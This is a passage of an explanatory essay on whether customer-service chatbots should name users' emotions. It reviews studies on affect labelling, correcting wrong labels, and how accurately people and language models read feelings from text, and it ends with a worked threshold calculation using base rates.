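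Nook and colleagues suggest that choosing a word may "crystallize" a vague feeling by fixing one interpretation of what caused it. Someone who decides that she is angry, for example, has more or less decided that somebody is to blame. Naming a feeling may also take effort that people then can't spend on changing it. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and an earlier experiment by other researchers found the opposite effect, with healthy people who labelled their reactions to recorded stories feeling better after trying to regulate them.

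The earlier experiment gave people a list of labels, whereas Nook and colleagues let them find their own words. A chatbot also supplies the word, so the earlier result may be the better guide to how customers react. But neither experiment is a close match, because participants described their own feelings instead of being told what they felt. They were also looking at pictures chosen to be unpleasant, so we can't tell from the results whether the word "frustrated" makes a calm person frustrated.

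The findings raise a doubt about a common pattern in customer service, in which an agent names a feeling and then immediately tries to talk the customer out of it, as in "I know you're frustrated, but delays are normal at this time of year." If naming a feeling makes it harder to change, the first half of that sentence undermines the second. The chatbot could explain the delay without mentioning frustration and let the customer decide whether the explanation makes her feel better.

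### Calm, annoyed and angry users

A calm customer has no anger to reduce, so telling her she is upset can only leave her calm or make her hostile. A plain answer is at least as safe. She will probably correct or ignore a single mistake, but the risk of escalation grows if the chatbot keeps saying she is upset after she has denied it. By the time she writes "STOP telling me I'm upset", she is upset, and someone who reads only the end of the conversation might think the chatbot had been right from the start.

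The evidence is thinnest for people who are mildly annoyed. If a customer is slightly irritated by a late parcel and the chatbot says she must be furious, she might laugh at the exaggeration and feel less annoyed, or she might take it as permission to complain more strongly than she had intended. The idea that words crystallise feelings suggests the second outcome is more likely, because a word can shape a vague irritation more easily than it can shape calm or rage. Saying nothing carries little risk here, as the customer has not asked anyone to respond to her mood.

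Angry users have the most to gain from a correct label, but they may also resent a wrong one more than other users do. Suppose the customer with the double charge is now angry, and the chatbot says, "I understand you're worried about your payment." The word "worried" suggests the double charge might not have happened, when she knows it did. She has to insist both that the shop took her money twice and that she is angry. A plain answer about the refund would not have started a dispute about how she feels.

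Even a correct label may achieve little if the problem remains. In Crolic and colleagues' research, angry customers had similarly good opinions of the company whether they dealt with Jamie or the automated centre when the simulated chat gave them a clear answer and confirmed that the camera would arrive in time.

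## Can careful wording or a quick correction prevent the harm?

Suppose the customer who typed "refund status??" has a meeting in five minutes, and the chatbot has mistaken her haste for anger. It could word its reply in several ways. Every version below also tells her that the refund will arrive on Friday.

| Reply | What it takes for granted | How she can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat statement: "You're upset about the delay." | She is upset, and the delay is the cause | She has to contradict the chatbot |
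| Hedged statement: "It sounds as if you're upset about the delay." | Her message came across as upset | She can say she isn't upset, but can't easily deny how she sounded |
| Open question: "How are you feeling about the delay?" | She has feelings about the delay and may want to discuss them | She can type "fine" or skip the question |
| Comment on the situation: "Six days is a long time to wait." | Six days counts as long | She can disagree about the wait without mentioning her feelings |
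| Direct answer: only the date | She wants the date | She has nothing to reject |

A hedge such as "you sound upset" weakens the claim about the user's feelings but adds a claim about their message. If the user replies that they aren't upset, the chatbot can answer, "I only said it sounded that way", which leaves them defending how they wrote the message, including its punctuation. A hedged label can therefore be closer to tone-policing than it seems.

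The evidence that hedging helps is weak. Nearly all the emotion labels in *Trying too hard* were hedged, as in "You appear worried", yet people still responded better to plain messages without labels. Unhedged labels might have done worse, but nobody tested them. No one seems to have run an experiment that gives one group an unhedged wrong label and another group the same label with a hedge.

An open question about feelings can't name the wrong emotion, but the customer has to answer it, and the chatbot then has to respond sensibly. A shop's chatbot that asked about feelings and then recited the refund policy would brush the customer off, much as Bickmore and Schulman's animated character Louise did. A closed question such as "Are you upset about the delay?" is quicker to answer, but it still suggests an emotion the customer may not feel.

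Commenting on the situation has a practical advantage, because the chatbot can check a six-day wait against the order record. Human speakers earned more trust when they named the emotion than when they named the situation, but they could see the emotion they were naming. For the customer in a hurry, giving only the date is probably best.

### A computer that checked its description

In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (1999), Klein, Moon and Picard combined a hedged emotion label with an invitation to correct it. This is the frustrating-game experiment that Bickmore and Schulman took as their model. A fuller account appeared in 2002.

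Seventy people, most of them students at MIT, spent five minutes collecting treasure in a computer game for a chance to win $100. For about half of them, the character kept freezing while the clock kept running, apparently because of a slow internet connection. The computer then gave each player one of three questionnaires. One did not address feelings. Another let players report problems and describe their feelings, but the computer didn't respond to what they wrote.

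In the third questionnaire, players rated their frustration from 0 to 10. The computer then put the rating into words, such as "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game," followed by "Is that about right?" A player who pressed "No" got a short apology and a list of corrections, such as a little more or a little less frustrated. After two failed rounds, she got another apology and a request to describe her feelings in her own words. A frustrated player who accepted the description got a message of sympathy and an apology for the computer's part in the bad experience.

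Everyone then played a version without delays for at least three minutes and could continue for up to 20. The game was deliberately dull, so Klein and colleagues treated longer play as a sign that frustration had eased. Among players who had experienced the delays, those with the sympathetic questionnaire played for about 16 minutes on average. Those whose feelings the computer ignored played for just under 12, and those who had only vented played for 9. The sympathetic questionnaire also led to longer play among people who had no delays and were less frustrated.

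Playing time is an indirect measure, and players' own satisfaction ratings afterwards did not differ significantly between the questionnaires. Irritated players might have kept playing to calm themselves down, but Klein and colleagues found no sign that the sympathetic questionnaire had increased irritation.

The bigger problem with applying this experiment to chatbots is that the computer hardly had to guess. It rephrased a number the player had just entered, so a serious mistake was unlikely. The researchers don't report how many players pressed "No" or how those players reacted. They also tested the hedge, the check, the sympathy and the apology together, so we can't tell what effect the chance to correct the computer had on its own. Klein designed the program for people who were already upset, believing that this style of listening doesn't help someone who only wants information.

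The sympathetic questionnaire led people to spend longer with the system that had frustrated them. A company could use the same technique to keep customers patient with a fault it had no plan to fix. Klein and colleagues discuss the potential for misuse in the longer version of the paper.

### How strong should the words be?

A chatbot can also be careful by choosing milder words. *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?* (Huang, Xu and Hong, 2026), a study of 51 people, compared three levels of emotional language across twelve situations, including a promotion, a breakup and the death of a loved one. Two language models drafted the replies, and the researchers edited them to be similar in length and amount of advice. The non-emotional replies kept to the facts and the situation. The moderate ones added brief sympathy, and the deeply emotional ones expressed much stronger empathy.

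| Style of reply | People who preferred it beforehand | Average satisfaction afterwards | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emotional | 6 | 4.96 | 2.41 |
| Moderate | 26 | 7.98 | 1.32 |
| Deeply emotional | 19 | 7.96 | 2.18 |

Moderately and deeply emotional replies satisfied people equally well on average, but opinions of the deeply emotional ones varied much more. After reading the replies, fourteen people came to prefer a more emotional style. Nine switched their preference from deeply to moderately emotional replies, often because they worried that very emotional ones could feel exaggerated or artificial. Nobody switched to the non-emotional style.

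Preferences tended to vary with the situation, though no two situations differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. People more often chose deep replies for a promotion or a dream job, and moderate ones for regret about past mistakes. After a breakup, they leaned more towards moderate and non-emotional replies.

Moderate wording seems like a sensible way to avoid overstating a real feeling. If a customer is slightly annoyed about a late parcel, "that's annoying" leaves her much less to correct than "you must be furious". But even the milder wording is wrong if she isn't annoyed at all.

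Each situation in the study had an obvious emotional meaning, and the researchers wrote replies to suit it, so no participant saw a reply that mistook relief for grief or offered sympathy to someone who only wanted to know a date. The low score for non-emotional replies is a good reason not to answer news of a death with bare facts, but it is weak evidence about how to answer "refund status??" Participants also chose among finished replies and couldn't write back to correct them.

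### Will people correct a wrong label?

Crisis negotiators use emotion labels deliberately, and some trainers teach salespeople to do the same. Black Swan Group, a negotiation training firm, also recommends the technique for business. Its *Labeling...It's Not Just For Emotions Anymore* (2018) traces labeling from psychotherapy in the 1950s to law enforcement in the mid-1980s, and describes a label as a "tentative" observation about the emotion a person's words or behaviour imply.

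The case for tolerating wrong labels is that the other person will correct them. In Black Swan Group's *What Hostage Negotiations Taught Me About the Power of Curiosity*, a negotiator describes using lines like "It seems like this situation feels overwhelming" and then staying silent. According to the article, people given that space "correct, confirm, and expand on what they really mean." On this view, a wrong label is almost as useful as a correct one because both get the person talking.

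This is a practitioner's account, and another from the same firm doesn't fit it well. Black Swan Group's *Negotiating When They Are Not Talking* describes Sam, who had migraines and post-traumatic stress. Police had surrounded his home for 18 hours. The negotiator named fear, mistrust, pain, confusion and frustration without getting a reply. The article says the labels made "all the difference", but Sam couldn't have corrected a wrong one if he wasn't speaking. The negotiator also had information about Sam's history, which is a much better basis for a label than two question marks.

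Negotiators count emotion labelling among their core listening skills, but there is little evidence that it works in real incidents. Grubb (2023), in *Effective police negotiation*, identifies the lack of validated or predictive models of effective strategies as one of the field's most pressing problems. A successful negotiation can involve labels, patience, a trusted relative and a promise of medical help, and it's difficult to know afterwards which mattered.

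The closest experimental test is Oostinga, Giebels and Taylor's *Communication Error Management in Law Enforcement Interactions*. In the first experiment, students imagined they had looked at an exam paper in advance, then answered questions in an online chat from a supposed exam board member whose messages were automated. In one version, the questioner made a factual error by calling the participant a sociology student. In another, the questioner made what the researchers call a judgment error: "Ok. So you are a rather unmotivated student." A third version had no error. In the second experiment, students imagined they had stolen a cash box and barricaded themselves in a room, and a supposed police negotiator made similar errors.

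Some participants didn't correct the mistake. In the first experiment, 17 of the 205 students let it pass, but only three of those had received the judgment error, and some of the three may have been unmotivated. In the second, 50 of 234 let a mistake pass, including 23 who had received a judgment error. These students were playing a part and may not have cared much about it. Even so, a negotiator or chatbot that took silence for agreement would sometimes have been wrong.

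Oostinga and colleagues excluded these people from their analysis, so the remaining results describe only those who objected. In the exam interview, a judgment error lowered rapport by 0.70 standard deviations and emotional trust by 0.52, compared with no error. Errors made no significant difference to trust, rapport or hostility in the barricade scenario. The trainers' claim therefore has more support in the barricade scenario, which is the kind of conversation it came from. But participants gave their ratings after the questioner had responded to their objection, so the ratings reflect that response as well as the original mistake.

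People who objected to a judgment error also wrote considerably more than people who had nothing to correct. A negotiator may welcome this, because a man explaining why he isn't angry is still talking and hasn't hurt anyone. But the customer with a meeting in five minutes wants to type as little as possible, and a message explaining that she isn't upset corrects the chatbot but uses up her time.

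Calling someone "unmotivated" criticizes their character and is probably more insulting than calling them "upset", so a wrong emotion label might damage rapport less than this error did. The experiments are still relevant to chatbots because they used typed conversations, with no voice or face to soften the mistake.

### What to say after a correction

When participants objected, the questioner contradicted them, apologised or accepted the correction. The table compares rapport after each response with rapport when there was no error.

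| Response, with its wording in the exam interview | Exam interview | Barricade scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Contradict: "I do not have it wrong." | Lower, by 0.91 standard deviations | Lower, by 0.62 |
| Apologise: "I had it wrong, I apologize." | Lower, by 0.47 | No significant difference |
| Accept: "I have noted everything." | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Defending the mistake was the worst choice for rapport in both settings. The best response in the exam interview was "I have noted everything," which left the participant's correction unchallenged and moved on without admitting an error. People in the group without an error received the same words.

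In the barricade scenario, an apology earned more emotional trust than accepting the correction did. CREST's *Communication error handling*, a summary from a British research centre on security threats, suggests that suspects in an interview mainly want an accurate record, while a person in crisis needs attention and sympathy.

CREST also says that accepting the error reduces hostility, as does the original paper's abstract, but the results are weaker than that. Hostility did not differ significantly between the responses in either experiment, though the difference came close to significance in the second. Hostility was also measured as a rating of how angry and irritable participants felt afterwards, which can't show whether their messages became more hostile during the chat.

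In a newer experiment, *Communication errors in online interactions* (Hope, de la Fuente Vilar and colleagues, 2026), 191 people from the UK and China judged errors in brief online conversations. Judgment errors reduced perceived rapport, and an apology was the most effective way to recover, especially for the Chinese participants. This is still indirect evidence about emotion labels, because the researchers define judgment errors broadly, as remarks that don't fit the other person's thoughts or feelings.

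The two settings in the earlier experiments suggest how a chatbot might choose between a brief acknowledgement and an apology. If the hurried customer writes, "I'm not upset, I just need the date," she wants the mistake corrected, and "Thanks, it's Friday" is enough. Someone who has described a bereavement and been told she seems angry has more reason to expect "Sorry, I got that wrong," followed by a response to what she wrote about the death.

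A chatbot can also sound kind while defending its mistake. For example, it might tell a user who has just denied being upset, "It's completely okay to feel upset." Offering another emotion, as in "Sorry, you must be worried, then," is risky too, because the user may have to correct a second guess. Klein's program at least stopped guessing after two failed corrections and asked for the player's own words.

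None of these experiments compared a short apology with a long one. Oostinga and colleagues tested only the most basic form and say that apologies have several components which need separate study. But a long apology delays the answer for a customer in a hurry by keeping the conversation on the chatbot's mistake. It can also repeat that mistake, as when "I'm so sorry for upsetting you" implies that a calm customer is upset.

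Human speakers may find it harder to recover from a mistake because it affects them too. In a companion paper, also titled *Communication Error Management in Law Enforcement Interactions*, errors during training left Dutch police and probation officers more stressed in crisis negotiations and more distracted in suspect interviews. A chatbot doesn't get flustered, so it should be able to accept every correction in a few words, unless its instructions require it to start each reply with sympathy.

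## How sure should a chatbot be before it names an emotion?

A chatbot will need fewer corrections if it names an emotion only when it is probably right. Its designers therefore need to know how often a reader guesses a writer's feelings correctly, which they can learn only by asking writers.

### How often readers get it wrong

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users in the United States submitted 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions each one expressed, choosing from a list of 27 or "neutral". Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each post. Three of the six people shared the poster's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. The table gives averages across the categories, with each group's labels decided by majority vote.

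| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that the author had also chosen | Share of the author's labels that they found |
|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 38% | 29% |
| People unlike the author | 36% | 24% |
| Language models | 38% | 50% |

The models identified more of the writers' emotions than people did, but the emotions they named were no more likely to be right than those named by people similar to the writer. When Li and colleagues merged the list of emotions into seven broad groups, such as joy and anger, the models' labels matched the writers' 57 percent of the time. Many of the models' mistakes therefore crossed these groups, rather than confusing similar emotions such as joy and excitement.

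Writers called 6.3 percent of their own posts neutral. Human readers called a little over 4 percent neutral, and the models called 0.1 percent neutral, or about one post in the whole collection. This result is the most relevant to the returns customer, because the models almost never concluded that a writer was expressing no emotion.

Posts that contained "thank you" or "happy" were easy to label. Readers did badly with Reddit comments taken out of their conversations, and with posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the writer had labeled as expressing love, excitement and optimism. The writers' own labels aren't a perfect standard either. They describe what each post expressed, which may differ from what the writer felt, and the researchers thought 9.2 percent of the labels clearly didn't fit the post.

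In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models against writers' own words for their emotions. They collected 33,679 Reddit posts containing phrases like "I feel afraid", hid the emotion word, and asked the models to supply it. One writer felt "afraid" after getting a film role, because they couldn't act and dreaded the director finding out, though many readers would guess "thrilled".

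The models seldom produced the exact word the writer had used, though some often identified the basic emotion behind it. Requiring an exact match is strict, since a model that answers "scared" instead of "afraid" fails. But the test was also lenient in one way, because every writer had named a feeling, so the models couldn't attribute one to somebody calm.

### Why agreement among readers is not accuracy

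Researchers who build emotion datasets usually pay several people to label each text instead of asking the writer what they felt. They treat the most common label as correct and score a model by how often it matches. If five people read "refund status??" and all choose "annoyed", a model that predicts "annoyed" is scored as correct, even if the customer was only in a hurry.

Kafetsios and Hess (2023), in *Reconceptualizing Emotion Recognition Ability*, note that a test of emotion reading can take its correct answers from experts, from a consensus within a culture, or from the person who had the emotion, and that this choice affects what researchers can conclude. They write mainly about faces, but the same is true of text. A consensus shows how a message comes across, which helps someone who wants to know whether her email sounds rude. But when a chatbot tells a customer "you're frustrated",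 it is making a claim about what she feels, which only her own report can check.

When judging whether a given emotion was present in a post, all five models that Li and colleagues tested agreed an average of 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the human readers. Much of this agreement is easy because most of the 28 emotion categories don't apply to any one post. But fewer than four in ten of the models' labels matched the post author's.

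Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five models each identify a user's emotion correctly 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 70 percent of the time, just like a single model. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many errors.

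Some newer models also seem to detect displeasure more often than people do. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with human annotators on 2,000 Reddit comments. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B chose "disapproval" more often than the annotators did, by 16 to 27 percentage points, and "annoyance" by about 10. They chose "neutral" less often, by 12 to 14 points. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, chose "neutral" 16 points more often than the annotators did.

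None of these annotators had written the comments, so the results can't show how often the models were wrong about what the writers felt. A smaller model trained on labels from the same collection matched the annotators' labels much more closely. A company should expect that from such training, but the model will also learn the annotators' mistakes.

### A robot that confused the story with the mood

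In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot. The robot was "proactive" in that it led the conversation, trying to arouse a particular emotion. GPT-4 wrote the robot's lines and judged the user's emotion from their words, while a separate program judged it from their face. Afterwards, users reported what they had felt.

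The language analysis matched users' reports in 45 percent of conversations. The face program was right 23.8 percent of the time, even when Dragut and colleagues counted only emotions it could detect. Random guessing would have been right 16.7 percent of the time. Users tended to look serious while they concentrated on the robot, and the program often classified this expression as disgust or anger.

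The language analysis was right in 12 of the 14 conversations that left people happy. It was wrong in seven of the nine that left them calm, seven of the eight that left them attentive and both that left them neutral. It may have done better with happiness partly because the robot tried to make everyone happy in the second conversation, so cheerful talk and cheerful moods tended to occur together. GPT-4's instructions also asked for the user's "most notable emotion", which does little to encourage an answer of "none". A designer could add "no clear emotion" as an option, but the models that labelled social media posts almost never used the neutral option they had.

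Dragut and colleagues found that the analysis often confused the subject of a story with the speaker's present mood. One user described being scared until they saw that somebody was okay, and then finding it a little funny. The word "scared" could lead the analysis to report a negative emotion even when the speaker felt fine. A shop's chatbot could make the same mistake with "My last delivery was a nightmare, so can I collect this one?", because the customer may now be in a good mood.

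Despite these errors, users gave the robot 3.6 out of 5 for understanding their emotions after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second. A company therefore can't use such ratings to check whether its chatbot identifies emotions correctly. The experiment was small, people spoke instead of typing, and GPT-4 is an old model, so 45 percent is a poor estimate for a current chatbot. The robot's trouble with calm people is more relevant to current chatbots, since newer models also underused "neutral" in the comparison with Reddit annotators.

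### People overestimate each other's distress

Human readers overestimate negative emotions too. *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception* (Genzer, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies with 2,463 people, plus a preliminary survey of 403. In the study of written text, 201 Americans read short accounts of real events and rated the writers' emotions from 1 to 7. They rated negative emotions about 0.4 points higher than the writers had, a standardised difference of 0.52, but did not significantly overestimate positive ones.

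People also overestimated strangers' negative emotions in videos and live conversations. To check whether people give high ratings to any emotion, Genzer and colleagues asked some listeners to rate their own feelings about a stranger's story. Those ratings were no higher than the storyteller's. The researchers acknowledge that storytellers may have understated their feelings, but think this is unlikely to explain a pattern that appeared in so many settings.

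Their explanation is that when one error is much worse than the other, it can make sense to commit the milder one often. A parent who treats a baby's grumble as an emergency loses some sleep, but a sick baby who is ignored may come to serious harm.

Overestimation was also linked to better relationships. In a three-week diary study of 100 couples with a new baby, people found their partners most responsive when those partners slightly overestimated their negative emotions. Ratings were lower when partners made large errors in either direction, and a second sample of 80 couples showed a similar pattern. Among strangers, listeners who overestimated more reported stronger empathy a few days later. Anat Perry, who led the research with Genzer, said in the Hebrew University's announcement that a bit of bias "can actually promote empathy and strengthen social bonds" (*We Think Others Feel More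 Strongly Than They Do*, Steigman, 2025).

The studies don't establish that the bias caused these benefits. An attentive husband may worry too much about his wife's mood and also do more to help her, and she may value only the help. Partners also overestimated each other's negative feelings only slightly, and in the second sample the overestimate was not statistically significant. *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* found that people did not, on average, overestimate a partner's anger during conversations about conflict. People who scored low on mindfulness, a tendency to pay attention to the present moment without judging it, overestimated the anger, while people who scored high underestimated it.

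Even if overestimation does help couples, a chatbot shouldn't copy it. Partners in the diary study recorded their guesses privately each evening. A man who thinks his wife is more tired than she is may wash the dishes without mentioning it, and she benefits from his mistake. But a chatbot that states the same mistaken guess tells the customer something false about herself.

Among strangers, the benefit was the listeners' own concern, which can lead a person to offer help. Nobody has shown that overestimating distress makes a chatbot more useful, and a chatbot can't issue a larger refund just because it judges a customer to be sadder. Overlooked unhappiness can also do lasting damage to a couple, because they have a long future together, whereas a customer loses very little if a chatbot misses her slight irritation while telling her when the desk closes. In the preliminary survey, people said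 they wanted others to judge the intensity of their emotions accurately.

### Working out a threshold

The parent with the crying baby and the shop with a chatbot both have to weigh one error against another. Let *b* be what a customer gains if the chatbot names her emotion correctly, and *c* what she loses if it names the wrong one, both compared with saying nothing about emotion. If the chatbot's label has probability *p* of being right, then:

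expected gain from naming the emotion = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*). If a wrong label does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 2 ÷ (1 + 2), or two thirds. The harms, benefits and rates in this and later calculations are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a chatbot.

Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 percent of upset customers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90 percent of those who aren't upset (its specificity). How often its flags are right also depends on the proportion of customers who are upset (the base rate), so it may not be 90 percent of the time. The table compares 1,000 customers at an opening-hours desk with 1,000 at a complaints desk.

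| | Opening hours, 10% upset | Complaints, 30% upset |
|---|---|---|
| Upset customers it flags | 90 of 100 | 270 of 300 |
| Other customers it flags by mistake | 90 of 900 | 70 of 700 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 79% |
| Total gain if the chatbot speaks at every flag (*b* = 1, *c* = 2) | −90 | +130 |

With the same detector, the chatbot should therefore not mention emotion at the opening-hours desk but may do so at the complaints desk. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a customer is upset by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine. A threshold of two thirds means odds of 2 to 1, so the odds before the flag must be better than 2 to 9, which means that more than about 18 percent of customers must be upset.

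This detector is probably better than anything a shop could buy. If a detector catches 60 percent of upset customers and wrongly flags 30 percent of the rest, a flag only doubles the odds that a customer is upset, so more than half of the customers would have to be upset before a flag justified a label. The language models that labelled social media posts were right 57 percent of the time even with seven broad groups of emotions, which is below the two thirds needed to justify a label. Nearly 94 percent of those posts expressed some emotion, according to the people who wrote them. The same models would probably be right less often among customers who mostly want to know when the shop closes.

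A vaguer label such as "unhappy" is more likely to be right than "disappointed", "worried" or "angry", because it covers all three. But it also shows less understanding, which lowers *b* and raises the threshold, so the chatbot may still not be sure enough to use it.

The relevant base rate can change within a conversation. Many customers who write a third message about a missing refund are upset, whichever department they contact. If one of them then writes "I'm not upset", the estimated probability that she is upset should fall sharply, though not to zero, since people sometimes deny an emotion so that their argument will be taken seriously. A company could estimate these rates by asking a random sample of customers how they feel before the chatbot answers.

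### Does a model know when it is unsure?

The threshold is only useful if the chatbot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the customers it rates as 70 percent likely to be frustrated are in fact frustrated. Inoshita and colleagues estimated each model's uncertainty by having it label every comment 40 times, with different amounts of randomness, and measuring how much its labels varied. They then checked whether the labels varied more for comments on which human annotators disagreed.

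The four models' answers varied only slightly more on messages that people found ambiguous. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a smaller model trained on the annotators' labels. A chatbot may therefore give almost the same answer every time to an ambiguous message, and a designer who treated this consistency as confidence would let it name emotions too often.

The researchers also adjusted the models' answers afterwards. The best method brought three models 12 to 14 percent closer to the annotators but moved Qwen3-8B slightly further away. The researchers concluded that training on similar text matters more than a model's size, but all four models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better. A shop would still have to test its chatbot against customers' own reports, because a model that matches the annotators' uncertainty may still give the wrong probabilities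 for what the writers felt.

### When the costs differ

The threshold should vary by emotion, since some wrong labels do more harm than others. The values below are again invented.

| What the chatbot might say | Gain if right (*b*) | Loss if wrong (*c*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds worrying", to someone whose rent is due | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| "You sound frustrated" | 1 | 2 | 67% |
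| "I can see you're angry" | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| "You must be delighted" | 1 | 9 | 90% |

"Angry" has a high threshold because the word may offend a customer who is only disappointed. "Delighted" has the highest because calling a miserable customer happy is a worse mistake. If the detector at the complaints desk were identifying anger, its 79 percent would be just below the threshold.

The formula also assumes that a correct label helps. In experiments by Han, Yin and Zhang, customers resisted a chatbot's sympathy even though something had gone wrong. If the label itself caused that reaction, *b* is negative for such customers, and the chatbot shouldn't name the emotion however sure it is.

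The harm of missing real distress lowers the threshold. Since *b* compares a correct label with silence, it includes any harm that silence would have done. If ignoring a distressed customer is so damaging that *b* rises to 18 while *c* stays at 2, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The chatbot should then name the emotion even at the opening-hours desk, where half of the flags are wrong.

When emergencies are rare, nearly all flags will be wrong. Suppose 10 users in 10,000 are in danger of harming themselves, and a detector with the same 90 percent accuracy looks for them. It will flag nine of them and 999 other users, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags will be right. Telling everyone it flags that they sound desperate is worthwhile only if each correct label does more than 111 times as much good as each wrong one does harm.

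That may well be true when a life is at stake. But the chatbot can also ask whether the user is safe or explain how to reach someone who can help, instead of staying silent or telling 999 people something false about themselves. A person who isn't in danger can answer or ignore this more easily than a statement that she is desperate, so *c* is smaller and the chatbot can act on a weaker suspicion.
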